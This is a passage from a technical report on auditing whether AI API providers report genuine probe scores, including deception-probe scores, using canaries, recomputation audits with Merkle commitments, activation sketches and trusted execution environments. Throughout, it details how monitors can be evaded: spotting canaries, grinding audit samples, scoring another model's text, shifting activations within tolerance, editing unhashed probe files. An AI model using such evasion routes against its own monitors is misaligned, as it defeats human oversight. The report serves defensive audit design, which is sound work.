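Honest providers will occasionally fail a canary, especially if the deployer compares only yes-or-no verdicts. Khatri found that numerical noise changed 0.076% of verdicts on identical prompts. At that rate, an honest provider would fail at least one of 299 canaries in about 20% of audits. Comparing the scores themselves avoids most of these failures. The deployer can also wait for a second failure before accusing the provider. It then needs 93 canaries instead of 59 to detect a provider that falsifies 5% of scores, but the risk of accusing an honest provider falls from 4.4% to about 0.2%.

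The formula assumes that the provider falsifies canaries as often as other requests. A provider that wants fewer alarms has no reason to change low scores, so low-scoring canaries would never catch it. If it falsifies half of the scores above the threshold, five canaries whose correct scores are above the threshold have a 97% chance of catching it. These canaries have to look like real misuse, so the deployer needs the provider's permission to send them. Otherwise, the provider may suspend the deployer's account.

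### What gives a canary away

A provider can spot canary inputs most easily when they are repeated. Providers often store the results of processing a prompt for reuse, so their software already detects repeated text. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that a provider could exploit this to evade audits that use special sets of prompts. Questions from public benchmarks are also easy to recognize, since anyone can download them.

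A provider can recognize even a well-written canary by the pattern of traffic it arrives in. Traffic meant to pass for a bank's customer service looks suspicious if a new account sends 300 unrelated questions at three in the morning, if every conversation ends after one message, or if alarming requests jump from one a month to fifty a week.

The best source of canaries is the deployer's own past traffic, with names, amounts and other personal details changed before the supervised session. The deployer should send the canaries through its usual account and servers, at times drawn from its real traffic, and include some long conversations. It can check whether the canaries are distinguishable by training a classifier to tell them from real requests. If the classifier does much better than guessing on examples it hasn't seen, the provider could probably build one too.

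A canary must also have a plausible score. Szajda and colleagues describe a similar problem in searching for a short route through many cities. A supervisor could plant routes of length 100 and ask for every route of that length, but a participant who keeps finding shorter routes will realize that the supervisor planted the ones of length 100. The participant can then return the planted routes and withhold the better ones. Szajda and colleagues warn that planted tests that look well hidden in theory can be very visible in practice.

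### Evidence from audits of text APIs

No published study appears to have tested canary inputs as a check on reported probe scores. The closest evidence comes from audits that try to detect whether an API runs the advertised model from the text it returns.

*Trust from afar*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested such audits on GPT-2, a small, old model. It compared a trusted copy with versions that had been fine-tuned, compressed or given a backdoor (hidden behavior that a secret trigger sets off), and with a responder that switched between models. Detection depended more on the choice of test inputs than on the kind of modification. The switching responder could defeat tests made of repeated tokens, but a single test that mixed different kinds of input exposed it. The backdoored version passed every ordinary set of tests but failed on the first input designed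 with the trigger in mind. A deployer with 3,000 canaries of one kind may therefore learn less than one with 100 varied ones.

Zhu and colleagues designed their audit to look like ordinary use. It sends each prompt to the API once and generates many responses to it with a trusted copy of the model. It then scores all the responses by how likely their words are under the trusted model and ranks the API's response among the others. If both models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so an excess of high or low ranks suggests a substitution. In their experiments, the audit detected compressed and fine-tuned models more reliably than two older tests.

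Such audits are harder because honest providers run the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by measuring how unlikely each response is under the claimed model, correcting for the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), and counting the responses that remain very unlikely. To set the alarm limit, the audit runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and chooses the strictest limit that each exceeds at most 5% of the time.

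The experiment simulated partial substitution by mixing real API responses from cheaper models with responses from the claimed model. The table shows how often 200 requests in the style of an ordinary user revealed a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
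| Qwen3.6-27B, served by another company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, served by its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The audit detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, which spanned two claimed models and two styles of request. When Mei and colleagues adjusted Zhu's test to tolerate the same legitimate configurations, it detected none of the 10% substitutions they tried it on. In the last two rows of the table, however, the substitute is the same old release, and whether the audit detects it depends on who serves it.

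The audit raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's offering of a model). Keeping the rate this low required knowing what honest providers do. When the audit left out settings that discourage repetitive text, the false alarm rate for short responses from the model developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%. The audit also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own instructions to every prompt, 79% of the time on short responses and 99% on longer ones. Hidden instructions would cause the same problem for probe scores, so a supervised session has to include them.

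An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API fees and took a few minutes on one GPU, but the auditor needs the weights of the claimed model, which rules out closed models. Canaries with reference scores don't require the weights, and each one is much more informative than an ordinary request. With 10% substitution, about 20 of the 200 responses come from the wrong model. The alarm limit for ordinary requests to Qwen was five surprising responses, and the audit still missed the old release from the other company 31% of the time, so most of the substituted responses must have looked normal. If 10% of canary scores are falsified and every falsified score is visibly wrong, 29 canaries give a 95% chance of catching at least one.

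*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses requests for random numbers as test inputs, because different models pick numbers with different biases. When 30% of requests went to a substitute model, the audit detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms, for pairs of models that were different enough. As in the canary formula, the number of requests needed grows logarithmically as the acceptable risk of missing the fraud shrinks, and is roughly inversely proportional to the share of substituted requests. But the audit also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same model, because of real differences in how they compressed the weights or ran the arithmetic. A contract for probe scores should specify these details, or an honest provider may fail the test.

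An audit can be much stronger if the API returns a log-probability for each token. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, Kim and Lee tried to detect whether an API serves a derivative of a known model without controlling the prompts. They measured success by AUROC, which here is the probability that a real derivative scores higher than a similar non-derivative from the same family, where 0.5 is guessing. Across 182 variants, they reached 0.85 to 1.00 with one log-probability per token, but the signal collapsed without it. The signal also failed against hidden instructions designed to defeat it. Kim and Lee recommend using such evidence for triage, not as proof.

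*Trust from afar* acknowledges that no statistical test can rule out a provider switching to the honest model whenever it recognizes an audit. As a remedy, it proposes a cryptographic proof that ties each response to a model the provider has committed to. *IMMACULATE* (2026) combines the two approaches by sending a few random queries that resemble normal requests and requiring the server to prove how it processed them.

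### Why explanations are harder to audit than scores

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) proved that checking a company's explanations can take too many queries to be practical. Their auditor gets a random sample of inputs, the company's decision on each one, and an explanation of each decision. An explanation is a region around the input and a simple rule that is supposed to match the company's classifier there. For example, a bank might say that it rejects nearly all applicants with incomes and debts in a certain range. The auditor wants to estimate how many of the explanations have rules that are wrong too often within their regions.

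The difficulty depends on the locality λ, which is the probability that a random input falls into the smallest of these regions. Whatever method the auditor uses, there is a classifier and a set of explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of inputs n satisfies

n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where ε is the larger of the two errors the auditor is willing to accept, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, the auditor needs a number of inputs roughly proportional to 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that succeeds with about that many, so the bound is close to the best possible.

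An auditor can test a rule only on other inputs that fall into its region. If there are too few of these inputs, good and bad explanations produce the same data. The regions can be tiny. In one example, the inputs lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the classifier gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers a share of the inputs no larger than 3^(1 − d). With 24 features, the number in the German Credit data, that limit is one in 94 billion.

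The bound doesn't apply to a canary with a reference score. Checking an explanation takes many inputs because it covers a whole region, but a probe score applies to a single input, and the deployer already knows the correct score for a canary. The number of canaries needed depends on f, not on the number of dimensions.

A fixed linear probe also avoids the problem of small regions, because the same w and b apply everywhere, which corresponds to λ = 1. An auditor who sees the activations can use this to check the scores against each other. A deployer sees only text, and the model can turn similar texts into very different activations. A deployer that also lacks reference scores is worse off than the auditor in the theorem, because no number of queries will expose a consistently weaker probe. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that outsiders need an auditor with more access to the model.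 For canaries, one supervised session may provide enough access until the model changes.

Canaries can miss cheating that is confined to a small region of inputs. The provider could report scores honestly except on prompts that contain some rare phrase, much like the backdoor in *Trust from afar*. If one request in a million contains the phrase, the deployer needs about three million canaries drawn from ordinary traffic for a 95% chance of noticing. Unlike the auditor in the theorem, the deployer can choose its own inputs, so a single canary containing the phrase would be enough, but the deployer would have to guess the phrase.

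## Spot-checking past scores by recomputation

Canaries work only as long as the provider can't recognize them. A spot-check audit avoids this problem by testing real exchanges after the provider has reported their scores. While the provider is computing a score, not even the deployer knows whether an audit will cover it.

An audit of probe scores has five steps:

1. Before service begins, the provider commits to the model's weights, the probe, the layer and the way of combining tokens.
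2. For every exchange, the provider records all the tokens (including hidden ones), the activations at the probe's layer or a compressed sketch of them, and the score. It sends the deployer a commitment to this record along with the response.
3. Later, the verifier, who may be the deployer or an auditor, draws a random sample of exchanges.
4. The provider opens the records of those exchanges.
5. Someone who has the weights runs the recorded tokens through the model, applies the probe, and compares the result with the reported score, allowing for the tolerance.

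The deployer already has the prompt, the response and the score, so the commitment matters most for what the deployer can't see. Without it, a provider that had reported a false score could search for hidden instructions that produce that score, then claim to have used them originally. The recorded activations help explain a mismatch. If they agree with the rerun but the score doesn't, the provider ran the right model but the wrong probe.

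Running a model over a finished text costs less than generating the text. *DiFR* puts the speed at three to five times that of generation, and the price of generated text at a few dollars per million tokens. Auditing 300 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would therefore cost about a dollar in computing, provided that the auditor has enough GPUs to load the model.

The detection formula for canaries applies here too, so auditing 59 exchanges gives a 95% chance of catching a provider that falsifies 5% of its scores. Uniform sampling is inefficient against a provider that falsifies only alarms. If one exchange in 1,000 should trigger an alarm and the provider suppresses them all, the verifier needs to audit 2,995 exchanges for the same chance of detection. The deployer can reduce this number by sampling from exchanges that its own staff or filters find suspicious. If 10% of those should trigger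 an alarm, 29 are enough.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree is a tree of hashes that lets a provider commit to millions of exchanges at once and open only a few. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general definition, but four records are enough to show how it works.

Call the records r1 to r4, each with its own random number attached, and let H be the hash function. The provider computes

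h1 = H(r1), h2 = H(r2), h3 = H(r3), h4 = H(r4)

h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4)

R = H(h12, h34)

and publishes only R, which is called the root. If the verifier asks for the third record, the provider reveals r3, h4 and h12. The verifier hashes r3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with that, and checks that the result equals R. If the provider had changed even one digit of r3, the result would no longer equal R. The other three records stay hidden.

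The number of extra hashes grows slowly with the number of records, from two for four records to 14 for 10,000. With SHA-256, 14 hashes take up 448 bytes.

A tree with one leaf per token is also useful within a single exchange, because the provider can open only the activation for token 57, for example. Limiting what is opened matters because anyone who collects enough activations with their token scores can work out a linear probe. It is safest for the provider to open records only to the auditor, who tells the deployer whether the scores matched.

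### Who can recompute a score

Anyone with the hardware, including the deployer, can recompute the scores if the weights are open. For closed weights, the deployer needs a third party, which could be an auditor working on the provider's premises or an escrow holder that keeps a sealed copy of the weights and uses it only for audits. The third party first has to hash the weights and compare the result with the provider's commitment, because otherwise the provider could hand over a different model from the one it serves. The deployer's customers may object to a third party reading their conversations.

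An escrow holder may not need the whole model to recompute a probe's score. The activations at layer 16 depend only on the first 16 layers, so half of a 32-layer model is enough for a probe at that layer. A thief who stole this half couldn't run the full model, but the escrow holder would need the full model to check whether it wrote the response.

Baser and colleagues propose a scheme for clients who have the weights but no GPU to rerun the model on. The provider commits to its activations and later proves that selected values match the commitment. This takes little compute, but *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a committed record can still contain invalid computation outside the region the verifier checks.

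### Why the commitment must come first

If the verifier announces which 1% of exchanges it will audit before the provider has committed to anything, the provider can run the genuine model on that 1%, produce flawless records, and save money on the other 99%. More generally, if the provider can still decide something after it learns which exchanges will be audited, it can act honestly on those exchanges and cheat on the rest.

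In *IMMACULATE*, the provider returns a commitment with every response. The provider records the model's raw scores for candidate tokens, which take about 1 KB per token. The auditor identifies itself only after receiving the response and the commitment.

The sample also has to be unpredictable. If both sides derived it from the root alone, the provider could change a random number in one record, get a new root and a new sample, and repeat until the sample contained no false scores. If the provider had falsified 5% of scores and the audit covered 59 exchanges, about one sample in 20 would be clean, so this would take a fraction of a second. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, combines the root with a value from a beacon, which is a public source of random numbers. In a test with 100 training steps, this selected steps 6, 11, 28, 39 and 100, but the test used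 a placeholder beacon of all zeros. A real audit would need a number that nobody could know before the provider published the root.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that if audits begin while the provider is still serving requests, the provider may learn from the early checks how often they happen and which parts the verifier prefers. They recommend waiting to audit until all the commitments are in, or changing the sampling strategy often.

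### SVIP and the sparse-autoencoder protocol

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to check that small companies renting out computing power for open models run the right model. The provider returns a vector of about 4 KB computed from the model's last-layer activations on the prompt. The user feeds the vector to a small network trained to recover information about the prompt, such as which words it contains, which should succeed only if the activations came from the right model. In tests with five models of 13 to 70 billion parameters, the check wrongly rejected an honest provider on 3.49% of queries on average and accepted a smaller substitute on less than 3%. In an early version, a provider could calculate a passing vector directly, without running any language model, and this worked 99.9% of the time. Sun and colleagues then added a secret that the provider doesn't know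 to prevent this.

The secret doesn't prevent parallel serving. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes SVIP as requesting the vector after service, which lets a provider answer users with a cheap model and the verifier with the genuine one. In Sun and colleagues' own description, the vector arrives with the response, but the weakness remains because the vector depends only on the prompt. The provider can run the genuine model over the prompt and let a cheaper one write the answer.

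In Liu's alternative, the provider commits first. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, almost all zero. Each number is the strength of one feature, which often corresponds to a recognizable concept. For Gemma-2-9B, the largest model Liu tested, the list has 131,072 entries, about 114 of them nonzero for a typical token. The provider keeps the 32 strongest features for each token, puts them in a Merkle tree with hashes of the prompt and the response, and sends its root with the response. The verifier then picks random tokens and asks the provider to open them.

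Liu tested the commit-first protocol and an SVIP-style check on 11 substitutes for two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B. The commit-first protocol caught all 11, while the SVIP-style check caught none. Recording and committing added at most 2.1% to the processing time when the server handled 32 requests together, and 18.5% when it handled one at a time.

These results depend largely on how the provider was assumed to cheat. The SVIP-style check could hardly have caught anything, because the provider answered every query from the genuine model. The commit-first protocol caught the substitutes because the provider committed to the substitutes' features. A provider that ran both models and committed to the genuine one's features would pass. Liu found that running both took 97% as long as honest service, which leaves little reason to cheat, but this was one measurement on one GPU.

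The scoring rule also needs more testing. The verifier measures how far the opened features deviate from those of the genuine model on 96 reference prompts, without rerunning the exchange. For Qwen, it rejects scores above 1.509. Liu calculates that a forger who never runs the model can't get below 44.24 with any set of 32 features. The calculation doesn't depend on who chose the features, so the same limit should apply to an honest provider's features for a customer's question. The honest runs all scored 1.509 or less, so they seem to have been repeats of the reference prompts, and the tests don't establish that ordinary traffic would pass. An audit that recomputes each exchange avoids this problem.

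All of this evidence comes from one author and from models with at most 9 billion parameters. The most successful substitute, fine-tuned to imitate the genuine model's activations, still scored 2.78 times the limit, but Liu did not test a provider that retrains a whole model for this purpose.

### Comparing compressed activations

Storing activations for later audits soon becomes expensive for a provider. One layer's activation in Llama 3.1 8B takes 8,192 bytes per token, so a bank with 10,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens a month would generate 82 GB of records each month. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that cuts this by a factor of about 1,000, which would reduce the bank's records to 81 MB.

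TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest values in the last layer's activations, once every 32 tokens. It keeps large values because rounding errors mostly affect small ones. Exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less passes through 128 points, so the provider stores its 128 coefficients instead of 128 positions and 128 values. The result fits in 258 bytes.

The verifier reruns the model on the text, finds the 128 largest values in its own activations, and uses the polynomial to look up the provider's values at those positions. Each value has an exponent, which gives its scale, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average where the exponents agree.

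| What differed between provider and verifier | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the GPUs or the software | At most 28 |
| The provider added a hidden instruction | At least 67 |
| The provider used another model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no errors in either direction, although they chose the limits after looking at the error statistics from their own experiments. They also found a small margin when the provider compressed the model to 8 bits.

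Activation-DiFR is more sensitive to compression. The provider and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix, then multiply each activation by it to get a short vector, with 2 to 32 numbers in most of the experiments. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so if two activations are far apart, their short vectors usually are too. With two output tokens, the distance between the provider's and the verifier's vectors separated a model compressed to 4 bits from the original with an AUROC above 0.999. A noisier mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, needed about four tokens, and up to 20 when the provider had compressed only the model's stored context to 8 bits.

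Neither sketch contains enough information to calculate a probe score, so the auditor still has to apply the probe to its own rerun. A linear probe resembles Activation-DiFR in that w·h is also a projection of the activation, though onto one direction instead of several. The token scores of a long exchange might therefore reveal a substituted model without a separate sketch, but *DiFR* tested only random directions, not a probe's.

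*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC to check text generated by computers whose owners nobody had vetted, so that the text could be used to train a reasoning model. Validators checked the work up to 100 times faster than the computers produced it, and could save more time by checking a random sample. Owners earned rewards for valid batches and were penalized for invalid ones. The setup resembles a probe audit, except that everyone involved had the model's weights.

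### When another model wrote the text

A match between activations shows that the agreed model could have processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect a provider that writes the response with a small model and then runs the large one over it. *DiFR* makes the same point about every method that compares internal states.

The figures in *DiFR* suggest that a provider can save money this way, although the paper also argues that it gains nothing because it has to run the large model anyway. If the small model costs a tenth as much per token as the large one, and processing a finished text costs a fifth to a third as much as generating it, the provider pays 30% to 43% of the honest cost for each token of the response. It has to keep both models loaded, but the fraud could still be well worth it if the price difference is big enough.

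Such a fraud defeats a deception probe. Suppose the small model tells a bank customer that an account has no fees, although the prompt lists them. The large model read this false sentence but did not write it, so its activations may look quite different from those of a model that is lying. The reported score would still match every recomputation.

An audit of a deception probe therefore also has to check the choice of tokens. *DiFR* does this with Token-DiFR, a method that repeats the provider's random choices from a shared seed. Common software picks each token by adding a random number to the model's raw score for every candidate and taking the highest total, so the verifier can work out which token should have been picked. Numerical noise can explain why the provider's token falls slightly short of the highest total, but if it falls far short, or if small shortfalls keep adding up, the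 provider probably used a different model or different settings. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit compression within 300 tokens.

If both the tokens and the score pass, the recomputed activations are also the ones the model had while writing, apart from noise, since generating a text and processing it in one pass involve the same arithmetic. A deception probe needs the activations from the time of writing. For this check, the auditor must have the full model, the seed and the provider's exact method of choosing tokens. Many providers speed up generation by letting a small model draft tokens for the large one to accept or reject, and *DiFR* did not test that case.

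### Auditing a closed model in pieces

Jin and colleagues designed their system, AFTUNE, for models whose weights must stay with the provider. It splits the model's layers into blocks and records the activations at the boundaries between blocks. The provider keeps these records and sends the client their hashes. The client later picks a block, and a trusted execution environment on the provider's side (hardware that isolates the computation) loads only that block's weights. The environment confirms that the recorded input and output match their hashes, recomputes the output from the input, and checks that the two outputs agree within a tolerance. Each block's output is the next one's input, so if every block passes, the whole computation was correct to within the accumulated tolerances.

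Most of the published measurements concern fine-tuning, where there is much more to record than when a model answers a request. Recording slowed training by 11% to 83%. For the largest model, Qwen3-14B, the slowdown was 11% to 28%, depending on block size.

A probe score depends only on the blocks up to the probe's layer, so with blocks of four layers and a probe at layer 16, there are four blocks to check. Checking just one isn't safe, because a provider can change the score by falsifying a single block. For example, it could run the first 12 layers honestly and then record a false activation at layer 16. A client that checks one block at random would catch this a quarter of the time, so it should either check all four or audit about four times as many exchanges.

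AFTUNE's experiments also showed that a loose tolerance is dangerous. Jin and colleagues looked for small changes to the recorded activations that would alter the model's output. With a common 16-bit number format, many of these changes were about as small as ordinary numerical noise, so no tolerance could reliably separate the two. The noise was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller with 32-bit arithmetic, which they recommend as the minimum precision for auditing responses. They add that a provider would rarely have time to find such changes while a user waits for an answer.

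A linear probe removes that obstacle. To lower a token's score by c, the provider only has to subtract c·w/‖w‖² from the activation, which takes a few microseconds. The probe in the four-token example has w = (2, −1, 2). If the auditor accepts any activation within a distance of 0.02 from its own, the provider can lower every score by 0.06, which is enough to bring the 1.65 that would raise an alarm down to a harmless 1.59.

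The problem gets worse in larger models. When each activation has 4,096 numbers, honest noise typically moves the score by only 1/64 of the most that a change of that size could, but a dishonest provider can choose a change that moves it by the full amount. An auditor who checks only the distance between activations therefore allows score errors up to 64 times as large as honest noise typically causes. The auditor can fix this by recomputing the score from their own activations and setting a separate, much tighter tolerance for the score.

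### Setting the tolerance

To set a tolerance, the auditor runs the same recorded tokens many times under conditions it considers honest, with different GPUs, batch sizes and software versions, and measures how much the scores vary. Which conditions count as honest is partly a matter of judgment. In *DiFR*'s experiments with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the gap between one widely used software package and another was about as large as the gap caused by compressing the stored context to 8 bits. An auditor who accepts both packages therefore cannot detect that kind of compression. A contract that names the hardware and software allows a tighter tolerance. As a shortcut, *DiFR* suggests making a small change that the customer would accept, measuring its effect, and using that as the limit.

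The auditor also needs to know how often an honest provider will exceed the tolerance, and estimating this takes many runs. In Liu's tests, none of 112 honest runs of Qwen3-1.7B exceeded it. If the true false alarm rate is p, the chance of 112 runs without a false alarm is (1 − p)^112. This falls to 5% when p = 2.64%, so the rate is below that with 95% confidence. At a rate of 2.64%, an audit of 300 exchanges would still produce about eight false alarms on average.

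| Honest runs, none above the limit | False alarm rate is below (95% confidence) | False alarms in 300 audits at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.57% | 13.7 |
| 112 | 2.64% | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.1 |

Liu set the limit at the highest of the 112 scores, so none of them could have exceeded it, but the formula still gives the same bound. The best single estimate is lower than the bound, at one false alarm in 113 audits, or between two and three in 300.

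The bound assumes that the honest runs are independent and resemble the exchanges the auditor will check. Liu's data show what can happen otherwise. The first 64 runs suggested a limit of 1.13, with a false alarm rate below 4.57%. Liu then made 48 more runs with new random seeds and a second version of the software, and 24 of them exceeded 1.13. The seeds mattered more than the software. An auditor who relied on the first limit would have accused an honest provider in half of these cases.

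False alarms also make fraud harder to detect. If the false-alarm rate really is 2.64%, an auditor checking 300 exchanges could wait for 15 mismatches before making an accusation, which keeps the risk of accusing an honest provider below 2%. The auditor would then have about a 96% chance of catching a provider that falsifies 5% of its scores, but only about a 13% chance of catching one that falsifies 1%. With no false alarms, that 13% would be 95%. More honest runs might well show that the true rate is lower. Rerunning 10,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would take 10 million tokens, which costs some tens of dollars.

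The audit has to compare each score with its own reference score, because measures of overall accuracy can miss simple fraud. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) describes this problem for scores that measure how much each training example influenced a model. If a company pays people for their data according to these scores, it can halve all the scores and save half the money. A customer who checks only whether the prediction error is acceptably small may not notice. The paper proposes testing whether the error is close to the smallest one possible, with the company doing most of the computing and the customer spot-checking it. AUROC can miss the same kind of fraud in probe scores, because it depends only on how the scores rank the examples. Halving every score leaves AUROC unchanged, but a score of 1.65 becomes 0.825 and no longer triggers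 the alarm.

A provider can also lower every score by slightly less than the tolerance allows. Each exchange would pass, but the errors would all be in the same direction. Averaging the differences between reported and reference scores over 300 exchanges reduces random noise by a factor of about 17, so a constant shift of half the usual noise would stand out. The auditor first has to measure any constant difference between its own hardware and the provider's, or it will mistake that difference for fraud. If the provider lowers only the scores that would have triggered an alarm, the average over all exchanges barely moves. But those scores end up just below the threshold, so the deployer can identify them and have the auditor check them first.

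## Running the probe in a trusted execution environment

A spot-check audit covers only a sample of past scores, and for a closed model the deployer needs a third party to rerun the computation. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could give the deployer evidence for every score while keeping the weights secret. A TEE is hardware that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and from its administrators, and can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code ran. AFTUNE used a TEE to recheck parts of past computations, but a provider could also run the whole service in one.

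If the model and the probe run together in a TEE, nobody has to rerun the computation to check the score, so numerical differences between runs don't matter. The correct score is whatever the agreed code computed in the original run. The same program also writes the response and scores it, so the deployer doesn't have to worry that the provider used a cheaper model to write the response and ran the genuine model only to score it.

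### From the chip to the score

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how attestation works in their report on a Google DeepMind pilot. The pilot didn't involve a probe, but with one the process could look like this:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor, which derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
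2. When the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that runs the model.
3. That program loads the weights, the probe, the settings and any hidden instructions, and hashes them too.
4. The deployer sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The processor signs a report containing the nonce, the hashes and the public keys that the TEE generated when it started.
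5. The deployer checks the report and encrypts its request with one of those keys, so that only the TEE can read it.
6. The program runs the model and the probe, then signs the score together with hashes of the request and the response.

Large models run mainly on GPUs, which need their own attestations. According to Red Hat (2026), Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs verify their own firmware before the operating system can communicate with them, and users can confirm that the GPUs are genuine.

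| What the deployer checks | What a provider could do if nobody checked |
|---|---|
| The certificates lead back to the chip manufacturers, and the firmware is recent | Sign with an invented key, or exploit an old flaw |
| The software hashes match a version that someone has inspected | Run software that makes up scores |
| The hashes of the weights, probe and settings match the provider's commitment | Swap the model or the probe |
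| The report contains the nonce the deployer has just sent | Reuse a report from before it changed the software |
| The encryption key is the one in the report | Attest one machine and answer from another |
| The signature covers this request, this response and this score | Attach an old, harmless score |

The deployer's software can do most of this automatically when it opens a connection. The keys then stay valid until the TEE restarts, and only the last check applies to every score.

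A software hash is useful to the deployer only if someone knows which software it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore recommend reproducible builds, where everyone who compiles the public source code gets exactly the same file. If the provider has substituted other software, one person can expose the substitution by compiling the source and publishing a hash that doesn't match. Someone also has to read the source, because if the approved software allows remote logins, an administrator could log in and change the code after the deployer has checked the attestation.

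Nobody outside the chipmakers can rebuild the lowest layers of firmware, because the source code is closed. The security firm CENSUS listed this as a limitation when it tested confidential GPUs in the cloud. Trask and colleagues consider the risk tolerable because the deployer already has to trust the chipmaker's signing key, and because every customer gets the same firmware, so a provider can't tailor it to one victim.

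### What the measurement can miss

An attestation covers only what has been hashed. The hashes taken at startup cover the software, but the weights of a large model may arrive separately, as they did in the DeepMind pilot. In that case, the attested program has to hash the weights itself and either exit if the hash doesn't match the expected value or include the hash in what it signs. Hashing a model with 744 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each would take about six minutes at 2 GB per second, but it only has to happen once per start.

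The probe is easier to overlook. A linear probe with 4,097 numbers takes about 16 KB, and an engineer might well keep it in a settings file with the layer number and the threshold. If the program doesn't hash that file, the provider can edit it without invalidating any signature. The provider could lower the bias b just enough to prevent an alarm, and the deployer would receive the false score with a genuine attestation.

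The threshold needs the same protection if the TEE returns only a yes-or-no verdict. If the TEE returns a signed score instead, the deployer can apply the threshold without relying on the provider's settings.

Ensuring that requests reach the attested machine is harder. A provider with 100 servers could attest one of them and answer most requests from the other 99. Companies often decrypt incoming traffic on a front-end server that then distributes the requests. If this server is outside the TEE, it can read each request and send it anywhere, so a valid attestation may belong to a machine that never handled the request. The deployer should require that only the TEE holds the decryption key, and reject any response whose score lacks a valid signature. The program must also sign scores only for responses it generated, or the provider could have it sign scores for another model's text.

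A provider could also withhold a signed score that would raise an alarm, then blame a network failure. If the program numbers its scores before signing them, the deployer will at least see a gap in the sequence.

Attestation may be most useful against accidents. The setting that switched off Anthropic's bioweapon filters on its feedback platforms went unnoticed for eleven months. If the setting had been part of the measurement, software that checked the hash could have refused to connect on the first day. This works only if someone has approved a configuration with the filters on, because a TEE will also attest a configuration that was approved with a mistake in it.

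### Reading activations inside a TEE

Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, has come closest to running a probe in a TEE. Its work builds on *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025), which argues for letting outside evaluators examine a model's internals. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, in a TEE with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. It used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that attaches small pieces of code, called hooks, to the model to copy out the activations as each layer runs.

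In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that the TEE added 33–38% to the running time with the hooks attached, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use. They published the results for Tinfoil, whose platform Pour Demain used. The 38% seems to come from a second model, which they don't name, though they give its running times in full.

| Setup | Second model, no TEE | Second model, TEE | Added by the TEE | Added for GLM-5.1 |
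|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Recording off, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not given |
| Recording off, with hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

"Recording" is a way to speed up text generation. Generating one token takes hundreds of GPU operations, and the processor normally has to start each one. Software can instead record the whole sequence once and replay it with a single command per token. The hooks don't run during a replay, so vllm-lens turns recording off. The processor and the GPU then exchange far more messages, and the TEE has to encrypt all of them. The second row shows that turning off recording accounts for most of the overhead, even without hooks.

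These percentages compare each setup with the same setup outside a TEE, so they understate how much the hooks slow the model down. With both the hooks and the TEE, the second model took 4.9 times as long as it did with ordinary serving outside a TEE. Most of that slowdown came from turning off the recording, which made the model 3.6 times slower even without a TEE.

A production probe could probably avoid nearly all of this overhead. The hooks let researchers extract any activations they like, but a linear probe needs only one multiplication and one addition per number in the activation. Engineers could include those operations in the recording and copy out a single score. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest a smaller change, where only the hooked layers run without the recording. Neither they nor Pour Demain appears to have tested a fixed probe this way.

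The experiment also didn't test whether rivals could keep secrets from each other, because anyone can download GLM-5.1. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which proposes a similar architecture for closed models, describes the underlying hardware as ready for production, but the layer that gives evaluators their measurements still has to be built and tested.

### The double-blind pilot

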